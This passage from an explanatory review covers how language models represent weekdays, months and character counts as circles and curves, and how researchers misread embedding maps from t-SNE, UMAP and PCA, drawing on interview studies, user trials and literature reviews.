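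The addition involves circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. The sum 14 is at position 0 on the circle of period 2 and at position 4 on those of periods 5 and 10. The addition depends mostly on 28 neurons in one layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons of this type in the layer reduced it only to 86%. A circle of months was present at the word "August", but at the place where the model adds, none was detectable until several layers later.

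Both results can be right, because moving a point on the circle changes which day or month goes into the calculation. That changes the answer whether the model then turns the circle or adds two numbers. The intervention by Engels and colleagues showed that the information on the circle affects the answer, but finding out how the model uses it took a second kind of experiment.

#### The space between two days

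A smooth circle also suggests that a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday means something, perhaps Monday at midnight. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where adding "very early" moved a day towards the previous one and "very late" moved it towards the next.

Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but the shifts were at most about 6°, compared with 44–60° between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of about the same size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time for an event by about a minute, while a push of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore encodes the time of day, but not in the positions between days on the circle.

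With uncertain phrases such as "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activations mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle, so they did not fill the gaps between days either. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays are seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring. They caution that weekdays are separate by nature, so a continuous property such as colour might give a different result.

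Their test with ordinary web text shows how easily a map can give the opposite impression. When they projected about 33,000 activations for weekday names onto the plane of the circle, the points for each day were scattered widely enough to fill the gaps between days. They then replaced the day in each text with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter shrank from 0.65 to 0.23 times the circle's radius, and seven distinct clusters appeared. Most of the points between the days were there because the surrounding text shifted all seven days together.

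### A curve for counting characters

Some properties seem to vary continuously. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first online October 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not letters, so it has to track how many characters are already on the line.

The researchers averaged the activations for each value of this count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. The points formed a twisted curve, partly like a corkscrew. Six components kept 95% of the variance of the averages, so the projection lost little. A linear formula can still predict the count from the activations very well, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, because a corkscrew path moves steadily along its axis as it turns.

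Neighbour lists would make this curve look strange. Nearby counts are similar, but as the gap between counts grows, the cosine similarity becomes negative and then rises again, so a count can be more similar to a distant one than to one at a medium distance. Gurnee and colleagues show that such ripples arise naturally when many points have to stay distinct in a few dimensions. Ten sparse autoencoder features covered the curve, each active over its own range of counts. They appeared in dictionaries of different sizes, though with some splitting by line width, so feature splitting does not make every set of features arbitrary.

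To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers removed the dimensions that contain it. This harmed the model's predictions mainly where a line break came next. In a more precise test, they changed the count in a particular sentence from 42 to another value $c$ by replacing the activation $a$ with

$$a'=a-\mu_{42}+\mu_c$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average activation for the count $c$. This changed whether the model started a new line, even when they altered only the six dimensions of the curve. The averages do hide some variation, because predictions of the count for individual tokens were typically off by about five characters.

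### What closeness says about computation

If two activations $x$ and $y$ are close, any single linear measurement of them has to give similar results. For a measurement with the weights $w$,

$$|w^\top x-w^\top y|\le\|w\|\,\|x-y\|$$

so weights of length 1 cannot separate two activations by more than the distance between them. This is a real constraint on the next step of the computation, but later layers can enlarge the difference. Gupta and colleagues moved an activation around the weekday circle at constant speed in an early layer. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Equal distances on the circle therefore had very unequal effects.

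Distant vectors can also work together closely. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one curve represents the number of characters so far and another represents the width of the line. The cosine similarity between matching points on the two curves is at most about 0.25. But an attention head, a component that compares information from different tokens, does not use the ordinary dot product $x^\top y$. It computes

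$$x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,y$$

with two matrices it has learned. Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose matrices rotate one curve onto the other with a small offset, so that the similarity is nearly 1 when the line is almost full. A neighbour list based on the original vectors would not have suggested this connection. A tool could compute another list for each head, after multiplying the vectors by its matrices.

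Features with similar directions have similar immediate effects when they are equally strong. They need not be active on the same inputs, and they may have different effects at different strengths. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that made a language model perform four different tasks, depending on how much of it he added to the activations. The four scaled versions have a cosine similarity of exactly 1, so a neighbour list based on cosine similarity could not distinguish them. He also trained two vectors that each produced one task but, when added together, produced an unrelated one. Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so ordinary features may be more predictable.

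## What studies of users have found

People can draw wrong conclusions from correctly computed maps and neighbour lists if they misread them or use them to answer the wrong question. Researchers have interviewed users of embeddings, timed them as they worked, tested what people see on maps, and reviewed how published papers use them.

### What users say they do

Before building the Embedding Comparator, Boggust and colleagues interviewed 13 people who worked with embeddings: seven in machine learning, three in computational biology and three in the digital humanities. Some wanted to know why one model performed better than another. Others used embeddings to study subjects such as proteins or novels. Both groups worked in much the same way. They compared maps of two spaces to see the overall structure (the "global check"), and they picked objects and compared their nearest neighbours (the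 "local check").

One interviewee was studying how literature personifies non-human characters. The map showed separate groups, such as professions and types of education. The interviewee then looked up the neighbours of known character types such as "pilot" and found new personifying words such as "train conductor".

Nine of the 13 researchers relied heavily on maps, and comparing neighbourhoods was critical for 11, especially when the map showed no clear groups. But they had to choose the objects themselves, and many considered their choices unprincipled. Those who studied language or proteins picked cases they already knew about, such as words with a known change of meaning, and feared they would find nothing unexpected. Those who studied models picked objects they expected to be difficult or revealing, and worried that other researchers would accuse them of cherry-picking. That worry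 is justified, because ten striking examples from a vocabulary of 50,000 words can show that changes exist but not how common they are.

Several interviewees also distrusted t-SNE because its maps vary so much with the settings and the random start. One had stopped using it, saying, "You can tease apart whatever you want from t-SNE." Another had similar doubts about aligning spaces with Procrustes. But maps had also led to discoveries. One interviewee noticed an unexpected structure on a map and later wrote a paper about it.

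Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed nine experts, all of whom had used projections and many of whom were sceptical of them. Two worried about clusters that the method itself creates. Another pointed out that a good model can have a messy map, but still used maps to "create the figures that biologists can appreciate". A fourth found t-SNE useful mainly when a model had already learned what it was supposed to, because the groups were then easy to recognise. Others saw only a "blob of points" when the data was unlabelled.

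Five of the nine participants looked up the neighbours of points they had chosen. Two others, who worked with larger models or datasets, found this too slow for anything except illustrating a result. Sivaraman and colleagues were surprised by how strongly the participants doubted the maps, given that displays of a map's errors already exist. They suggest the doubts may have arisen because most participants were not specialists in dimensionality reduction.

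The interviews included only 22 people in total, too few to show how common these habits are. Both teams were also looking for problems that a new tool could solve. Still, people in both groups had trouble knowing where to look in a large collection. The Embedding Comparator therefore sorts objects by how much their neighbours have changed, and Emblaze suggests groups to examine.

### A trial with 15 people

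Boggust and colleagues then tested whether their tool, the Embedding Comparator, helped 15 people from their own organisation, mostly graduate students and engineers, who had all worked with embeddings. Each person compared word embeddings trained on books from 1800 to 1810 with others trained on books from 1990 to 2000. They spent half of the session with the Comparator and half with a computational notebook, a document in which people write and run code. The notebook came with code for drawing maps and listing a word's neighbours. The order was random, with seven people starting with the Comparator and eight with the notebook.

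Participants thought aloud, and the researchers used recordings to count the participants' insights and theories. An insight was any remark that a word or type of word had a meaningfully similar or different representation in the two spaces. A theory was a proposed reason for an insight, or a wish to look at the original data or models to understand the insight better.

| Average per person | Notebook | Embedding Comparator |
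|---|---|---|
| Time to first insight | 8 min 13 s | 1 min 16 s |
| Number of insights | 4.1 | 10.7 |
| Number of theories | 0.3 | 1.7 |

All three differences were statistically significant, but the sample was small and results varied widely between people. The time to the first insight with the notebook had a standard deviation of 7 minutes 54 seconds, almost as large as the average. For the number of insights, the reported p-value of 0.004 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 2 to 11 extra insights. The tool probably helped people say more about the two spaces, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

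A larger problem is that an insight did not have to be true. Some clearly were, such as the change in the meaning of "aids", but others were harder to judge. One participant saw that the neighbours of "content" had changed from words about satisfaction to words about substances, and guessed that one of the collections contained more scientific writing. Participants could not check such ideas because they did not have the original books.

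The Comparator could also lead users to wrong conclusions faster. It puts the words with the fewest shared neighbours at the top of the screen, and some words will be there only because their neighbours vary from one training run to the next. In a stricter trial, researchers could plant changes in the data, for example by swapping two words throughout one collection before training. They could then count how many planted changes each participant found and how many false ones they reported.

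The trial also cannot show which part of the tool helped. Unlike the notebook, the Comparator required no programming, scored every word, sorted the words by score, drew each word's neighbourhoods side by side, and linked them to the maps. Participants gave much of the credit to the sorting. One said the "main thing that was useful" was having the tool put everything in order. In the notebook, nine people had to think of words that might have changed and look them up one at a time. One participant wrote a neighbour score much like the Comparator's, but it was too slow for more than about 40 words.

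A notebook that printed a list of the most changed words might therefore have closed much of the gap. To measure the value of linking, researchers would have to give one group the full tool and another the same tool with the links switched off.

There is less evidence for Emblaze. Three researchers used it on their own data for two to two and a half hours each, with no other tool for comparison, and Sivaraman and colleagues say that this is not a full evaluation. All three liked the suggested groups but were confused at first by the coloured stripes that show how much a group varies between models. The stripes are meant to prevent misreading, but users may need an explanation of them.

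### What people see on a map

In the trial nobody marked the answers as right or wrong. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*, did mark them, in a study of static maps. They showed 60 people maps of eight datasets, each drawn with 12 methods. The dots were grey, and participants used a lasso to select the following:

- all the clusters they could see;
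- the cluster that contained a highlighted dot;
- the cluster closest to a highlighted cluster;
- the densest cluster.

The researchers compared the first two kinds of selection with the known classes of the objects, and checked the distances and densities in the original space. Precision was the share of selected dots that belonged to the right class, and recall was the share of that class the participant selected. If a class has 120 members and someone lassos 100 dots, 90 of them from the class, precision is 90% and recall is 75%. Precision falls when a map merges two classes, and recall falls when it breaks one class into pieces.

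People found clusters most accurately on UMAP maps, with 89% for both precision and recall, followed by t-SNE maps with 85%. They also did best with these two methods when identifying which cluster a highlighted dot belonged to. Linear methods were better for comparing densities, as expected, since t-SNE and UMAP even out differences in density.

These are close to best-case results. Xia and colleagues used only datasets in which at least one method visibly separated the classes. For methods with a setting such as perplexity, 20 other people had picked the best of five maps after learning the number and sizes of the classes, which someone exploring an unlabelled collection would not know. Because every dataset contained real groups, the study could not measure how often people see clusters in data that have none. The datasets were also small, with at most 1,083 objects and 194 dimensions.

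*Understanding Bias in Perceiving Dimensionality Reduction Projections* (Doh, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) found that practitioners favour projections that clearly separate classes or clusters. *DumbleDR* (2021) asked people to pick "good" and "misleading" maps of image datasets, then used their choices to learn which quality measures predict human preferences. A program trained this way can imitate people's taste, including any preference for separation that the data do not justify.

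This preference leads people to a useful map when the data contain distinct groups, but to the map with the most convincing artefacts when the data are continuous. De Bodt and colleagues relate the appeal of such maps to basic rules of perception. People automatically treat things that are close together as similar and things in separate areas as different, and even someone who knows this impression may be wrong finds it hard to overcome. Experience may help somewhat. Xia and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts agreed fairly well about the quality of maps, while novices disagreed widely.

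### Which method for which task

In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers to examine how researchers choose their maps. The papers came from visual analytics, the field that develops interactive visual tools for analysing data. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. Jeon, Park and colleagues sorted the uses of the maps into seven tasks and used earlier experiments and benchmarks to decide which methods suited each.

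| Task | What the user wants to know | Better suited |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood identification | Which objects resemble this one? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Outlier identification | Which objects do not belong to a cluster? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Cluster identification | Which groups are there? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Point distance | How different are these objects? | PCA, multidimensional scaling |
| Class separability | How distinct are the labelled classes? | PCA, multidimensional scaling |
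| Cluster distance | How different are these groups? | PCA, multidimensional scaling |
| Cluster density | How varied is each group? | PCA, multidimensional scaling |

They counted a paper as misusing a method if it used the method for a task in the wrong half of this table. The share of proper use was high for the first three tasks and much lower for the other four, mainly because researchers misused t-SNE and UMAP for them. t-SNE accounted for the most cases of misuse, and UMAP had the highest rate. PCA and multidimensional scaling were misused too, in around half of the papers that used them. The pattern was similar in papers published after well-known guides to t-SNE and UMAP appeared in 2016 and 2019.

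Forty-four percent of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Others called t-SNE a "default option", or described t-SNE or UMAP as faithful to the data while using it for a task that depends on structure it does not preserve. One paper argued that t-SNE is stable because its optimization is non-convex, but non-convexity is one reason different starting layouts can produce different maps.

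The table is a reasonable first guide, but a method it lists as "better suited" to a task may still do it poorly. For finding similar objects, a neighbour list from the original space is more accurate than any of the four methods, and PCA can hide the distances between clusters, as it did with Li and Mossel's ten clusters. Jeon and colleagues call the table a heuristic that does not hold in every case.

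The misuse figures have limits. Many papers did not state their task, so the reviewers had to infer it from examples and user studies. Nearly all the papers also left out the settings, so the reviewers judged each method as a whole. Misuse here means a mismatch between method and task, which does not always produce a false conclusion. A researcher could judge the distance between two clusters from a UMAP map and happen to be right. The review shows that many researchers take this risk, but it did not measure how many reached false conclusions.

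### Why the habit persists

Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of these maps to find out why researchers choose unsuitable methods. Half worked in visual analytics and half in fields such as chemistry and bioinformatics. Four knew only of t-SNE, UMAP and PCA. Five followed the advice of colleagues, and one said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification." Two had asked ChatGPT, which suggested the same three methods. Three chose UMAP because they thought reviewers might object to anything less common.

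Eight of the 12 participants had adjusted settings by hand to get a map that was easy to interpret or pleasant to look at, usually one with well-separated groups. Four adjusted settings without understanding their effects. The preference that Doh and colleagues describe thus affects which maps get published, and readers who see these maps come to expect well-separated groups.

The team also interviewed eight specialists in dimensionality reduction. All eight agreed that misuse persists, as expected, since the team had recruited researchers who had written about the problem. Five blamed the misuse on convenience, because t-SNE and UMAP have polished, well-maintained packages and many alternatives do not. Two said that survey papers are too difficult for beginners, and two suspected that people are naturally drawn to well-separated clusters.

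Jeon and colleagues conclude that publishing more warnings will not be enough. They propose software that handles the repetitive parts of making a map but leaves the final choice to the user. Such software might estimate how much a user knows and warn about a doubtful setting. They also call for tutorials and for better promotion and maintenance of existing packages. Until then, they recommend a routine of four steps:

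1. Decide which of the seven tasks the map is for.
2. Choose a method and a quality measure that suit this task.
3. Adjust the settings to improve the score on that measure.
4. Display the remaining distortions on the map.

The third step replaces personal taste with a stated criterion, which should reduce cherry-picking, although a user can still choose the measure that favours the map they like. Jeon and colleagues have not tested whether the routine or the proposed software reduces misuse.

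### Can t-SNE find outliers?

In the table, Jeon and colleagues rate t-SNE as suited to finding outliers. This does not contradict Bergam, Snoeck and Verma's proof that t-SNE cannot show extreme outliers, because the two results concern different kinds of outlier.

The rating relies on the user study by Xia and colleagues, which had no task called outlier identification. In the closest task, participants saw a highlighted dot in each of eight datasets and had to select the cluster it belonged to. The dot marked the object that fitted its own class least well in the original space, so it usually lay near the border with another class. Participants did best with UMAP and t-SNE, at about 86% and 85% precision. The result therefore concerns whether people can tell which group a borderline object belongs to, and it is based on only eight such objects.

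The theorem, by contrast, concerns an object that is far from everything else. t-SNE pulls every dot in among its nearest neighbours, which can explain both results. If a borderline object's neighbours mostly belong to its own class, its dot lands in the right cluster, which counts as a success in the user study. The same pull hides how far away a remote object is. A test that scores a map higher for placing every highlighted dot inside a cluster therefore cannot show whether the map would leave a true outlier outside.

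Jeon and colleagues mostly mean the first kind, since they describe the task as checking labels by looking for objects whose membership is uncertain. For example, t-SNE might help someone notice a picture of a cat labelled "dog", because its dot would have the wrong colour for its cluster. t-SNE would be a poor choice for finding a fraudulent payment that resembles no other payment. Their more general claim that t-SNE and UMAP separate outliers from clusters effectively does not hold for remote objects, which both methods hid in Bergam and colleagues' experiments.

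### Maps in four sciences

Visual-analytics researchers build tools for making maps, so their habits may differ from those of other scientists. For *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) closely read 71 papers, 20 each from biology and chemistry, 17 from business and 14 from physics. PCA was by far the most common method, perhaps partly because many of the datasets were small. Where papers reported the number of dimensions, the average was 2,186 in biology and 751 in chemistry, but only 19 in business and 12 in physics.

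The questions differed too. Of the papers, 65% compared several clusters and 48% gave meanings to regions or axes of the map. Only 13% discussed a single point, and 7% discussed outliers, usually meaning points far from any cluster, the kind that t-SNE hides.

Many of the scientists used a map to confirm what they already expected. In one physics paper, researchers measured honey with an electronic "tongue" and made a PCA map of the results. They took the separation between honeys from different flowers as evidence that the device could tell them apart. The expert who liked t-SNE best when the groups were already familiar used maps in a similar way.

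Cashman and colleagues found frequent mistakes. Some researchers read distances between clusters from maps that do not preserve them, a mistake also found in the visual-analytics papers. Others gave meanings to the four quarters of a map, or ran statistical tests on the reduced data as if they were the original measurements. The two reviews are not fully independent, because Jeon co-wrote both and both use the study by Xia and colleagues to judge which methods suit which tasks.

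Cashman and colleagues also consider PCA inappropriate for finding clusters, because people in that study found them more accurately with t-SNE and UMAP. This is fair when the aim is to discover unknown groups, which PCA may hide, but less fair when the aim is to check whether known groups differ. PCA never enlarges a distance, so a gap between two kinds of honey on a PCA map is also present in the full measurements, whereas a gap on a t-SNE map may be mostly an artefact of the method.

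Groups can be distinct even when a PCA map shows no gap between them. In a chemistry paper on turmeric, PCA did not clearly separate three species, but a method that used the species labels separated them with seven components. Such a method can find a separation by chance, so the result needs testing on new samples. To check whether groups are distinct, Cashman and colleagues suggest training a classifier on all the dimensions instead of judging by eye from two.

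None of the 71 papers used the interactive analysis that visual-analytics tools offer. Some authors may have explored their data interactively and published only the final figure, but Cashman and colleagues think scientists prefer standard methods because others can reproduce them more easily. More complicated methods, including t-SNE, were more common where an established package drew the figures and helped users interpret them, as viSNE does for single-cell measurements.
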